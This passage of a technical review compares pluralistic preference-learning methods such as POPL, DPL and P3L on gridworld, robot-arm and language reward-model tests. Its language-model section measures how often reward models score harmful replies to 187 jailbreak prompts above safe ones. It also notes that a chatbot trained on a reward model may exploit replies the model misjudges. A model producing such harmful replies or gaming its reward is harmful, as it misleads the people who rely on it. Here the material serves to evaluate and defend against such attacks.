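The published results are maps of how often the agent visited each tile, averaged over the ten chosen policies. They clearly show which door the policies used, but they don't include success rates or travel times, so a reader can't tell whether POPL's policies reach the goal as quickly as a policy trained for one group alone.

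### Speed and safety on a robot arm

The 2024 version had no robotics test. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues added one in the February 2025 revision, and RLJ, the journal of the Reinforcement Learning Conference, accepted the paper the same year. The test uses two tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks: pressing a button and reaching for a target position.

One group wants the task done quickly, and the other wants the arm's joints to turn slowly, which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues treat as safe. Write $r_{\text{task}}$ for Meta-World's own reward, $T$ for the maximum number of steps, and $\lVert\Omega_t\rVert$ for the overall angular velocity of the joints at step $t$ (the square root of the sum of their squared velocities). Let $u_t$ be 1 until the arm reaches its goal and 0 afterwards. The groups' rewards at each step are

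$$r_{\text{speed}} = r_{\text{task}} - \frac{10}{T}u_t - 0.1\,\lVert\Omega_t\rVert$$

$$r_{\text{safety}} = r_{\text{task}} - 10\,\lVert\Omega_t\rVert - \frac{0.1}{T}u_t$$

So each group gives its own concern a weight of 10 and the other group's a weight of 0.1. The conflict may be milder than these weights suggest, for two reasons.

The penalties are on different scales. Suppose $T$ is 500 and the arm moves for 100 steps with an average angular velocity of 1. The speed group's penalty for movement is then $0.1 \times 100$, or 10 points. Finishing 100 steps sooner would save it only $100 \times 10/500$, or 2 points. Cutting the joints' total movement by a fifth would save the same amount, so the speed group also has good reason to want economical movement.

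The other reason is that the safety penalty hardly depends on how fast the arm moves along a given path. Halving the speed halves the angular velocity but doubles the number of steps, so the total penalty stays the same. The formula discourages unnecessary movement rather than speed. Squaring the angular velocity would have fixed this, because halving the speed would then have halved the total. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later penalties, which gives the safety group some reason to put off moving. The groups may therefore still have wanted different behaviour, but a policy that suits both would be easier to find than the labels "speed" and "safety" suggest.

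For each task, the experimenters trained one policy on each reward function for a million steps and saved a copy every 100,000 steps. They recorded 600 demonstrations from the copies and cut 150-step segments from them. As in the gridworld, they then ranked the segments for each group by their probability under that group's trained policy. They call these trained policies optimal, but a million steps of training doesn't guarantee that.

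Behaviour cloning again came before the search. POPL drew 512 comparisons every 25 generations, filtered on 256 of them at a time, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each MultiCPL run took 50 gradient steps with 16 comparisons per step. The experimenters repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds.

They scored each set of policies by how well its best catered policy for each group did under that group's reward, and by the average score of its best compromise policy. On both tasks, POPL tended to have better catered policies for both groups and a better compromise than MultiCPL. It also beat plain behaviour cloning. The paper shows these results in box plots but doesn't state the size of the gains in the text. For button pressing, it also shows a single run in which some of POPL's policies did well under both reward functions.

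A compromise score is hard to interpret unless the experimenters put the groups' rewards on a common scale. In the example above, the safety group's penalty for movement is $10 \times 100$, or 1,000 points, while the speed group's two penalties total at most about 20. A small improvement for the safety group would outweigh anything the speed group gained or lost.

Best-of-set scores also favour methods whose policies vary a lot. If the scores of 500 policies are normally distributed, the best will be about three standard deviations above the average, so doubling the standard deviation doubles that gap even if the average stays the same. POPL adds noise to every policy in every generation, so some of its advantage could come from this variation. Adding the same amount of noise to the cloned policy, without using any comparisons, would show how much.

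### Are repeated runs a fair rival?

MultiCPL has no mechanism for making its policies differ. Every run minimises the same penalty on the same pooled comparisons, and the description of the method suggests that every run starts from the same cloned weights. If so, the runs differ only in which comparisons they draw. In the robotics test, each run draws 50 batches of 16, or 800 comparisons. If the groups are equal in size, about 98 per cent of runs get between 46 and 54 per cent of their comparisons from each group, so no run is likely to draw a sample uneven enough to favour one group.

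Longer training wouldn't solve this problem, since it would bring every run closer to the same compromise, though it might have produced better compromises. In the gridworld test, MultiCPL trained 500 policies for only 20 gradient steps each. The same 10,000 steps could have trained 20 policies for 500 steps each. The methods could also change their weights by different amounts. If MultiCPL used Adam, the optimiser that the experimenters used for cloning, 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 would move each weight by about 0.02 at most. If POPL's learning rate of 0.2 is the standard deviation of its noise, 1,000 generations of noise without selection would typically move a weight by about 6. Gradient steps are much better aimed, so this doesn't prove that MultiCPL had too few, but the comparison mixes the effect of lexicase selection with that of a much wider search.

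Repeated runs would be a stronger alternative if each run trained on fewer comparisons. Suppose each run used only ten, chosen at random, and the groups disagreed about half of all comparisons. A given comparison contradicts group 1 only if the groups disagree about it and it came from group 2, which happens a quarter of the time. A run would therefore see nothing that contradicts group 1 with probability $(3/4)^{10}$, or about 0.056. Out of 500 runs, about 28 would see nothing that contradicts group 1, and about another 28 would see nothing that contradicts group 2. Ten comparisons might be enough to shift the cloned policy towards one door, because it can already cross the grid, which ten comparisons couldn't teach it to do.

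Random subsets would work much less well for a small group. If group 1 supplied only 5 per cent of the data, by the same calculation fewer than one run in 500 would avoid data that contradicts it. Lexicase selection might do better, because a small group's policy can survive whenever one of the group's comparisons comes early in the shuffle. An experiment with unequal groups could test this, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say only that both tests mix labels from the two groups, and don't report what happens as one group shrinks.

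The experiments also lack a benchmark for the best score achievable from the data. Running CPL on one group's comparisons alone would provide one. This needs group labels, but it would show what a designer loses by not having them. Without this benchmark, the results show that POPL beats MultiCPL but not how close POPL comes to serving each group well.

Both tests are easier than real data in other ways. The labels contain no random mistakes, because each group's policy ranks the segments by exact probabilities. As in the stateless task, the groups differ in only one respect, so the search does not need to identify which of a person's opinions go together. The labels also fit CPL's model of preferences perfectly, while people's choices may not.

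### Measuring a whole front

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning usually judge a set of policies by the quality of its Pareto front rather than by its best members. A common measure is hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of the results that at least one policy in the set matches or beats, bounded below by a reference point the researcher chooses. The table uses made-up scores for the speed and safety groups and a reference point of (0, 0).

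| Policies in the set (speed score, safety score) | Best for speed | Best for safety | Best average | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 2), (2, 9) | 9 | 9 | 5.5 | 32 |
| (9, 2), (6, 6), (2, 9) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 48 |
| (9, 2), (8, 4), (6, 6), (4, 8), (2, 9) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 56 |

In the top row, each policy covers a rectangle with an area of 18. The rectangles overlap in a square with an area of 4, so the total is 32. Adding the policy that scores 6 with both groups adds another 16. The two larger sets have identical best-of-set scores, but the set with five policies has a larger hypervolume because it offers more trade-offs. Hypervolume would also distinguish POPL from MultiCPL if only one of them had filled in the middle of the front.

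Hypervolume depends on the choice of reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), the (6, 6) policy alone has a hypervolume of 36 and the two specialists together have 32. Moving the reference point to (−5, −5) reverses the order, with 121 for the (6, 6) policy and 147 for the specialists. A large gain in hypervolume can also bring users little benefit. Suppose all weightings of speed against safety are equally common among users, and each user gets the policy that suits them best. Their average score is 7.25 with the two specialists and only 7.33 with all five policies, although the hypervolume rises by three-quarters.

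Averages of this kind are called utility-based measures. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) uses them alongside hypervolume to evaluate IPRO, a method for finding Pareto fronts. At each step, IPRO also gives an upper limit on how far any undiscovered Pareto-optimal result could be from those already found. POPL offers nothing similar, so a designer who uses it can't tell whether the search has missed a group. However, methods like IPRO solve an easier problem, because they are given the objectives.

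Coverage compares two sets directly. The coverage of set B by set A is the share of B's policies that some policy in A matches or beats on every objective. Suppose A is the three-policy set from the table and B contains policies that score (8, 1), (5, 5), (4, 4) and (3, 9). A covers all of B except (3, 9), so its coverage of B is 75 per cent. B covers only (2, 9), a third of A. Researchers need to calculate coverage in both directions, because low coverage of B by A doesn't mean B is better. They need to remove near-copies first, since 100 copies of one bad policy would count 100 times.

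Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues could have calculated all these measures in the robotics test because they wrote the groups' reward functions themselves. But none of them measures whether a user could find the right policy. Dominated policies don't affect hypervolume, so adding 495 useless ones to a set of five good policies would make choosing much harder without changing the score. A more practical test would simulate a new user who makes, say, five comparisons, select the policy that passes most of them, and record how well it serves that user's group.

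## Tests on language-model reward models

The largest model in the POPL experiments is a seven-billion-parameter language model. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues reused a test from the DPL paper. The hidden context in this test is the criterion an annotator applied, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The test checks whether a reward model trained on both kinds of comparison still gives high scores to harmful replies.

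### Two criteria in one dataset

The comparisons come from HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. Each item has a conversation with an AI assistant, two possible final replies, and the annotator's choice between them. Annotators judged which reply was more helpful and honest in one part of the dataset, and which was less harmful in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues pooled the two parts and trained reward models without labels showing which criterion applied.

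Even after the data were pooled, a model could at first infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, while most in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests. To prevent this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite criterion. The helpfulness judgements on the provocative prompts, where the two criteria conflict most, therefore came from GPT-3.5 rather than from people.

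The labels are also noisy. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the human annotator, the two agreed 63 per cent of the time, which is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. Two independent judges who each picked the better reply about 75 per cent of the time would also agree on about 63 per cent of pairs. POPL's gridworld and robotics tests had no mislabelled preferences, so the language-model test is harder for its strict pass/fail rule.

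The two "groups" are sets of instructions, not groups of people. Most people want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, so a reward function that matched only one criterion would probably suit few of them. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call a model that neglects harmlessness unfair to the harmlessness group, but the test provides little evidence about fairness between people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues built their reward models from Llama-2-7B. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues took the standard reward model trained on the pooled data and varied the 4,096 weights of its last layer. They ran POPL with a population of 1,000 for 100 generations, then drew 100 reward functions at random from the last generation.

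Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on a newer model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares newer reward models that predict distributions of scores, including ones built on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but it tests them on five general reward-model benchmarks, not on pooled comparisons with a hidden criterion.

### How DPL represents disagreement

For each reply, DPL's network produces the parameters of a distribution of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested two forms.

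The mean-and-variance form has two outputs, which set the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a normal distribution. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ is the probability that a score drawn from $a$'s distribution is higher than one drawn from $b$'s:

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 0.92. Raising the first standard deviation to 2 lowers the probability to 0.69. As with an ordinary reward model, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice.

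The categorical form has ten outputs, which give the probabilities of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. Write $p_i(a)$ for the probability that reply $a$ has the $i$th lowest score. Counting ties as half,

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} p_i(a)\,p_j(b) + \tfrac12\sum_i p_i(a)\,p_i(b)$$

To see how the network can learn a wide distribution, suppose that two criteria are equally common, and that one ranks a reply above all others while the other ranks it below all others. The reply then wins half of its comparisons with every ordinary reply, good or bad. A single score can't reproduce this, because a score that ties with a good reply must beat a bad one. The categorical form can reproduce it by giving the disputed reply a probability of 1/2 at each end of the scale and placing the ordinary replies in between. The mean-and-variance form can come close with a large standard deviation,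 but a normal distribution puts most of its probability near the middle, where neither criterion would place the reply.

A reply usually appears in only one comparison, so the network has to learn the width of its distribution from similar replies. The width represents disagreement in the data, not a shortage of data, so it needn't shrink as the number of comparisons grows. B-REx, by contrast, samples reward functions from a posterior, and more data usually makes those samples more alike.

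### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset with a version of $r^2$, the share of variation that a statistical model explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within a reply's distribution}}$$

If the mean scores of different replies have a variance of 3 and the average variance within a reply's distribution is 1, then $r^2$ is 0.75. A lower value means that more of the variation comes from information that isn't in the model's input.

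| Training data | Mean and variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, with the criterion hidden | 0.53 | 0.41 |

With both forms, $r^2$ is lowest on the pooled data, as expected. But a designer with only pooled data would find the number hard to interpret, because a value of 0.53 indicates a mixture of criteria under one form and a single criterion under the other. The categorical form's values may be lower partly because its training includes a bonus for spreading probability over several scores. Inconsistent answers also lower $r^2$, so the designer can't tell from it whether annotators hold different values or make mistakes.

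A designer can still treat a wide distribution for a reply as a reason to inspect the data and perhaps record more of the context. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about DPL, one of the method's developers calls detection its main use.

### Scoring by a low quantile

The distributions also allow cautious scoring like POPL's. Siththaranjan and colleagues score each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$ for a normal distribution.

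Suppose a harmful reply has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a safe reply has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful reply has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −3.65, compared with −0.66 for the safe reply. A system that ranks replies by their 1st percentile therefore chooses the safe one.

This rule doesn't penalise harm more than unhelpfulness. A refusal may also be disputed, since it is better on harmlessness but not on helpfulness. The rule favours the refusal only if the low end of the model's score range is lower for the harmful reply, so testing is needed to show whether the rule works.

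### The test and its results

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful reply that a chatbot would normally refuse to give. The jailbreak prompts in this test bring helpfulness into conflict with harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues took them from a published collection that included replies from ChatGPT and Claude. They kept the prompts to which one chatbot had replied safely and the other harmfully, which gave them 187 pairs of replies.

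The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts on which the reward model scores the harmful reply higher than the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of comparisons in the helpfulness test set on which the model scores the reply that annotators chose higher than the other reply. A good reward model has a low jailbreak rate and high helpfulness accuracy.

| Method | Training data | Score used | Jailbreak rate (%) | Helpfulness accuracy (%) |
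|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | Single score | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | Mean | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 1st percentile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical DPL | Both | Mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 1st percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |
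| B-REx | Both | Mean | 28.3 | 67.5 |
| B-REx | Both | 10th percentile | 27.8 | 50.4 |
| POPL | Both | Mean | 17.6 | 66.1 |
| POPL | Both | 10th percentile | 15.0 | 65.7 |

The model trained only on harmlessness rarely scores the harmful reply higher, but it does no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained only on helpfulness is the most accurate on ordinary prompts but scores the harmful reply higher on more than half of the jailbreak prompts. Standard training on both gives a result in between.

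These helpfulness comparisons are hard to predict, so the accuracies may look low. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models on HH-RLHF, and the baseline results stayed below 0.74. Those results are ROC AUC rather than accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.

POPL has the lowest jailbreak rate of the methods that use a mean or single score on the pooled data, and Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues emphasise this result. When both methods use a low quantile, categorical DPL does better than POPL on both measures, with a jailbreak rate of 13.4 per cent against 15.0 and helpfulness accuracy of 66.2 per cent against 65.7, though Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe POPL as competitive. Low-quantile categorical DPL also does slightly better on both measures than POPL with a mean score.

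The two methods use different percentiles. The 1st percentile of 100 reward functions would depend on only one or two of them, which may be why Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose the 10th. They don't report how POPL's results change with the percentile, so we can't tell whether another choice would have closed the gap.

B-REx loses almost all its helpfulness accuracy at the 10th percentile. Its sampler took 200,000 steps, twice the number of candidates POPL evaluated, so a smaller search doesn't explain the failure. Most of the low scores may come from samples with unusually large weights.

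### How much the differences mean

Every jailbreak rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 187. The low-quantile rates correspond to 28 prompts for POPL and 25 for categorical DPL.

With 187 prompts, a rate of 15.0 per cent has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 11 to 21 per cent for POPL and 9 to 19 per cent for categorical DPL, so they largely overlap.

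Both methods were tested on the same prompts, so they can be compared by counting the prompts that one got right and the other got wrong. POPL failed on 28 prompts and DPL on 25. The evidence for DPL would be strongest if all 25 of its failures were among POPL's 28. The methods would then differ on three prompts, all in DPL's favour. Even so, if each difference were equally likely to favour either method, all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time. The test therefore doesn't show which method is better.

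POPL's advantage over standard training is larger, with 33 prompts for POPL using its mean score against 47 for standard training. If the two results came from separate samples of prompts, the difference of 7.5 percentage points would have a standard error of 4.2 points, so the evidence would be suggestive but not conclusive. Since the prompts were the same, the evidence would be fairly strong if the two models disagreed on 40 prompts or fewer, but the published totals don't show how many they disagreed on.

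Categorical DPL shows the clearest improvement in the table. Switching from the mean to the low quantile reduced its failures from 60 prompts to 25 without lowering its helpfulness accuracy. With the mean, both forms of DPL had higher jailbreak rates than standard training, so the benefit came from using the distributions cautiously rather than from learning them.

These calculations treat the prompts as independent, so they understate the uncertainty if many prompts were variations on the same request. They also leave out differences between training runs, for which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues give no error bars. In every pair, the safe and harmful replies came from different chatbots, so a reward model might sometimes have responded to a chatbot's style instead of the harm.

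### Did the set of reward functions help?

POPL's mean score doesn't require a set. Each of the 100 reward functions multiplies the same features $\phi$ by its own weights $w_k$, so the average of their scores is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k\cdot\phi = \bar w\cdot\phi$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the weights. This is a single reward function of the same kind. Subtracting each function's median score only adds a constant, which doesn't change which reply scores higher. So the jailbreak rate of 17.6 per cent comes from one reward function, which POPL found by an unusual route.

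That function is still useful. A designer could reach the same jailbreak rate by using the standard pooled model on a random 65 per cent of prompts and the harmlessness-only model on the rest, but helpfulness accuracy would drop to about 62 per cent, compared with POPL's average of 66.1 per cent. However, the experiment doesn't show that lexicase selection was necessary. Refitting the last layer with a different penalty or giving some comparisons more weight might produce a similar result.

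The 10th percentile does depend on the differences between the 100 functions, and using it reduced the number of failures from 33 to 28. Even if only five prompts changed and all five improved, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so the table's only direct evidence that POPL's variety helped is weak.

The results also don't show whether the set contains a good reward function for each criterion. If it does, one member should come close to 72.6 per cent helpfulness accuracy and another to a 3.7 per cent jailbreak rate, the figures for the single-criterion models. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues could have used a few labelled comparisons to choose a member for each criterion, as they did in the stateless task, but the table covers only the mean and the 10th percentile.

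Theorem 1 gives little reason to expect the members to separate by criterion, because each pair of replies has only one label, even after relabelling. Mistaken labels would make separation even harder.

### Cost and assumptions

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues claim two practical advantages over DPL. The first is that POPL works on an existing reward model and takes less than an hour on one Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU, whereas DPL requires training a new reward model.

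The speed is plausible because POPL reuses each reply's features. With 50,000 comparisons, scoring all 1,000 candidates takes about 200 billion multiplications, which an A100 can do in under a second. Scoring a new reply with 100 reward functions takes little more computation than scoring it with one.

This saves a designer who already has a reward model another round of training. A designer starting from scratch has to train one either way, and POPL's search adds to that time. DPL should take about as long as standard training because it changes only the number of outputs and the training loss. *Preference Learning in Alignment* calls it "almost a drop in replacement".

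The second claim is that POPL doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of rewards, whereas DPL needs either a normal distribution or suitable bins. This is a fair criticism of DPL's mean-and-variance form, which can't represent two opposed groups well. It applies less to the categorical form, which can approximate many shapes with its ten bins and gave the best low-quantile result. *Diffusion Reward Models* also proposes a way to predict a distribution for each reply without choosing its shape in advance.

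POPL is restricted too, because all its reward functions share the same frozen features. The spread of their scores also depends on the noise level, the length of the search and the size of the weights. If a fifth of the functions give a reply a low score, that doesn't mean a fifth of people would object to it.

### From reward models to chatbots

In the abstract of the 2025 version, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues list "large language model (LLM) fine-tuning" among the settings in which they verified POPL. The reward model was a fine-tuned language model, but the experiment used it only to rank replies that other chatbots had written. It didn't train a chatbot, let alone a set of Pareto-optimal ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues more accurately call the test jailbreak detection. In an earlier abstract, they claimed only that POPL learns sets of reward functions.

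The same limit applies to DPL. Siththaranjan and colleagues expect a chatbot to give the harmful reply if the reward model used to train it scores that reply higher, but they don't train a chatbot to check. An and Du later described DPL as reducing downstream vulnerabilities, which goes further than this evidence supports.

A reward model's rankings could be a poor guide to the behaviour of a chatbot trained with it, for at least two reasons. The chatbot could behave worse than the rankings imply, because training searches for high-scoring replies and may find kinds that the reward model misjudges, even though it ranked the 187 test pairs well. The chatbot could also behave better, because it may keep habits from its earlier training, such as refusing certain requests, even if the reward model would score a harmful reply higher.

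*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows how far reward models and language models can differ after training on the same data. The experimenters trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,000 pairs of replies, about either medicine or finance, and tested them on 799 others. The reward models scored the harmful reply higher on 88 and 96 per cent of the test pairs. Language models trained directly on the pairs gave the harmful reply the higher length-adjusted probability on 54 to 71 per cent, compared with 25 per cent before training. The language models didn't learn from the reward models' scores, and the probability of a given reply isn't the same as what a chatbot would write. Even so, the gap is large enough that a reward model's jailbreak rate shouldn't be taken as a chatbot's.

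*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* comes closer to the missing experiment. It fine-tunes Llama-3-8B as a policy on HH-RLHF conversations labelled by three types of simulated user, who prefer long, short or medium-length text. But it aims to learn one policy for the average user and measures how well that policy's implied rewards rank replies, so it doesn't test a set of policies either.

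An easier first step would be to have a chatbot write, say, 16 replies to each prompt, then select the reply that each of POPL's reward functions scores highest. People could then judge whether the selected replies were harmful and whether they differed usefully from one reward function to another. This would test POPL on replies that the chatbot actually writes, without the need to train 100 chatbots.

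## Comparison with other methods, with and without labels

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared POPL with B-REx, MultiCPL and DPL. Other methods for learning from conflicting preferences differ mainly in what the data must record. Some work with anonymous comparisons, while others require named groups or objectives, or a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator. Collecting labels takes effort and can compromise annotators' privacy, so a designer needs to know how much the labels improve the result.

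### Mixtures of reward functions

A mixture model assumes that people fall into a fixed number of types, each with its own reward function. Designers usually fit one by expectation-maximisation. This algorithm estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, then refits each type's reward function with each annotator's comparisons weighted by that probability, and repeats both steps.

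Let $\rho_k$ be the share of people who belong to type $k$, and $P_k(c)$ the probability of a choice $c$ under that type's reward function. For an annotator who made the choices $c_1, \ldots, c_n$,

$$P(\text{type } k \mid c_1,\ldots,c_n) = \frac{\rho_k \prod_i P_k(c_i)}{\sum_j \rho_j \prod_i P_j(c_i)}$$

Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and each of an annotator's choices has a probability of 0.8 under the first type and 0.2 under the second. After one choice, the probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 0.8, and after three it is 0.98. With anonymous comparisons, the algorithm has to treat every choice as if it came from a different annotator, so it can't combine evidence this way.

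EM-DPO uses expectation-maximisation to fit a policy for each type of person. Chidambaram and colleagues tested it on simulated people who made one choice each. MaxMin-RLHF is instead meant to produce one policy that everyone can share. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the MaxMin-RLHF objective as the worst-case reward across subgroups. This objective requires a reward function for every subgroup, which a designer could get from group labels or a mixture model.

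Mixtures have an advantage over POPL when annotators make mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula assigns some probability to mistaken choices, so scattered mistakes needn't lead to an extra type. However, the designer has to choose the number of types, and expectation-maximisation can converge to a poor solution if it starts from unsuitable reward functions.

### Ensembles that match the split of opinion

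Anonymous comparisons often can't identify the hidden groups, so Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) set a more modest goal in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They look for an ensemble, a weighted set of reward functions, that reproduces the split of opinion on each pair of replies. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer the first reply, reward functions with 70 per cent of the total weight should score it higher. The ensemble's calibration error is the average of $(\hat p - p^*)^2$ over prompts and pairs of replies, where $p^*$ is the share of annotators who prefer the first reply and $\hat p$ is the share of the total weight on reward functions that score it higher.

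A small ensemble can have low error. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error on a pair is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 reward functions, this is at most 0.01, so $\hat p$ is typically within about ten percentage points of $p^*$, however large the population is.

This shows that a good small ensemble exists but gives no way to find it, because nobody can observe the annotators' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt where every split of opinion is known exactly. In practice, they add reward models one at a time and train each one to reduce the remaining error.

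Their ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function, but this is easy to achieve. When preferences on a pair split 70 to 30, a single reward function has an error of at least 0.09, while two equally weighted reward functions that contradict each other on every pair have an error of 0.04.

An ensemble can also be perfectly calibrated without representing anyone. Two populations with different rankings can produce identical data, as in the earlier handover example. An ensemble of one population's rankings may therefore be perfectly calibrated for the other population, in which nobody holds those rankings. A chatbot using such an ensemble could vary its answers in the right proportions on each pair, but the ensemble would be a poor source of catered policies.

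POPL's selections are close to calibrated in the worked examples from the theory section. In the example where each of the six rankings received a sixth of the selections, every pair splits evenly, as it does in the data. In the example where both groups preferred the right to the middle, the split on each pair differs from the data by one-twelfth. POPL may therefore reproduce the overall split of opinion better than it identifies the groups behind it.

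Halpern and colleagues also show that a designer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. They intend this to exclude extreme views, but it could also exclude a minority. If 5 per cent of people reject the majority's choice on every pair, their reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 95 per cent of the time, and removing it from a perfectly calibrated ensemble raises the error from 0 to only 0.0025.

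### Directions instead of groups

People may differ by degree rather than fall into groups, for example in how much they value brevity or humour. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for the dimensions along which they differ. For each comparison, they subtract the features of the rejected reply from those of the chosen one:

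$$z = \phi(\text{chosen}) - \phi(\text{rejected})$$

They then apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. PCA finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as the last layer of a reward function, and together these functions make up a Decomposed Reward Model. PCA doesn't show which end of a direction is better. A direction that separates short replies from long ones could serve people who like either, so a designer has to consider both signs.

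The method needs no group labels, but it also makes little use of the annotators' choices. PCA depends on the data only through the matrix

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}] - \mu\mu^{\top}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $z$. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves $zz^{\top}$ unchanged, so the choices affect the directions only through $\mu$. If two equal groups make opposite choices on the same pairs, $\mu$ is zero and the choices have no effect at all. PCA then finds the main ways in which the replies differ, whether or not anybody cares about those differences.

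The directions may still be useful, because people often disagree about the more obvious differences between replies, and a new user's answers can show which differences matter to that user. Luo and colleagues describe the link between PCA and preference learning as approximate.

They extracted 100 directions from about 550,000 comparisons, using the features of a two-billion-parameter reward model. The best direction predicted preferences about humour with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent for a single reward function, and preferences about user-friendliness with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 51 per cent. Because they used the test data to pick the best of the 100 directions, some improvement would occur by luck. With 80 test comparisons, the best of 100 directions that guessed at random would score about 64 per cent. The gains on humour and user-friendliness are far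 too large for luck to explain, but the gain from 73.3 to 73.5 per cent on a general benchmark is small enough to be luck.

### P3L

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to robots and other agents that act over many steps. Language models already have useful features from pretraining, but many control tasks have no pretrained model, so their method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), first learns features from recorded behaviour.

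1. A network learns to turn each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. PCA finds a few main directions, between two and ten in the experiments, in the differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected segments. P3L keeps both signs of each direction.
3. A new user makes some comparisons, and P3L uses them to give each signed direction a weight. The user's reward function is the weighted sum.
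4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy for the user on that reward function.

To learn the embeddings without identities, the network looks at a segment $\tau_1$ twice, with different parts hidden each time. Training pulls the two resulting embeddings together and pushes the embedding of another segment $\tau_2$ away, by minimising

$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert\phi(\tau_1 \mid m_1)-\phi(\tau_1 \mid m_2)\rVert^2 - \lVert\phi(\tau_1 \mid m_1)-\phi(\tau_2 \mid m_1)\rVert^2 + \alpha\right)$$

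Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the amounts hidden, and $\alpha$ is the margin by which the other segment should be further away. This step doesn't depend on what anyone preferred. The choices affect only the PCA, where they change at most the average difference. Nearly everything the anonymous version learns about preferences therefore comes from the new user's own answers.

If annotator identities are available, P3L uses them when it learns the embeddings. It pulls together the embeddings of two segments that the same annotator preferred and pushes away the embedding of a segment that a different annotator preferred, so people's preferences affect which features the network learns.

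For the new user's weights, let $d$ be the embedding of the segment the user preferred minus the embedding of the other. The weight on direction $w_i$ is

$$k_i = \frac{\exp\left(\text{average of } \log\sigma(w_i\cdot d)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\text{average of } \log\sigma(w_j\cdot d)\right)}$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the averages run over the user's answers. Suppose there are two principal components, and so four signed directions. The user cares only about the first component, so $w_1 \cdot d$ is 2 for every answer, while $w_2 \cdot d$ is 2 for half of them and −2 for the rest. The first component gets a weight of 0.53 and its reverse gets 0.07. Both signs of the second component get 0.20 and cancel out. The user's reward function is therefore 0.46 times the first component, with no contribution from the second.

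### Recombining directions or choosing from a set

P3L can give a new user a combination that no annotator wanted, whereas POPL can offer only the policies or reward functions its search has found. Kalra and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm with four users, each of whom wanted it to reach a different goal. They trained P3L on three users' comparisons and adapted it to the fourth with 30 answers. It then predicted that user's choices with 94 per cent accuracy without identities and 100 per cent with them. One would expect this if the directions describe ways the arm can move rather than the preferences of the users in the data.

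P3L's flexibility requires more computation and user feedback at deployment. POPL can provide a policy suited to a new user after a few comparisons, but P3L has to run reinforcement learning for each new user, which took ten million steps for a simulated humanoid. Its main experiments also used between 15 and 250 answers from each user. A kitchen experiment with four possible tasks used 180, although a user could have named the task they wanted, such as moving the kettle.

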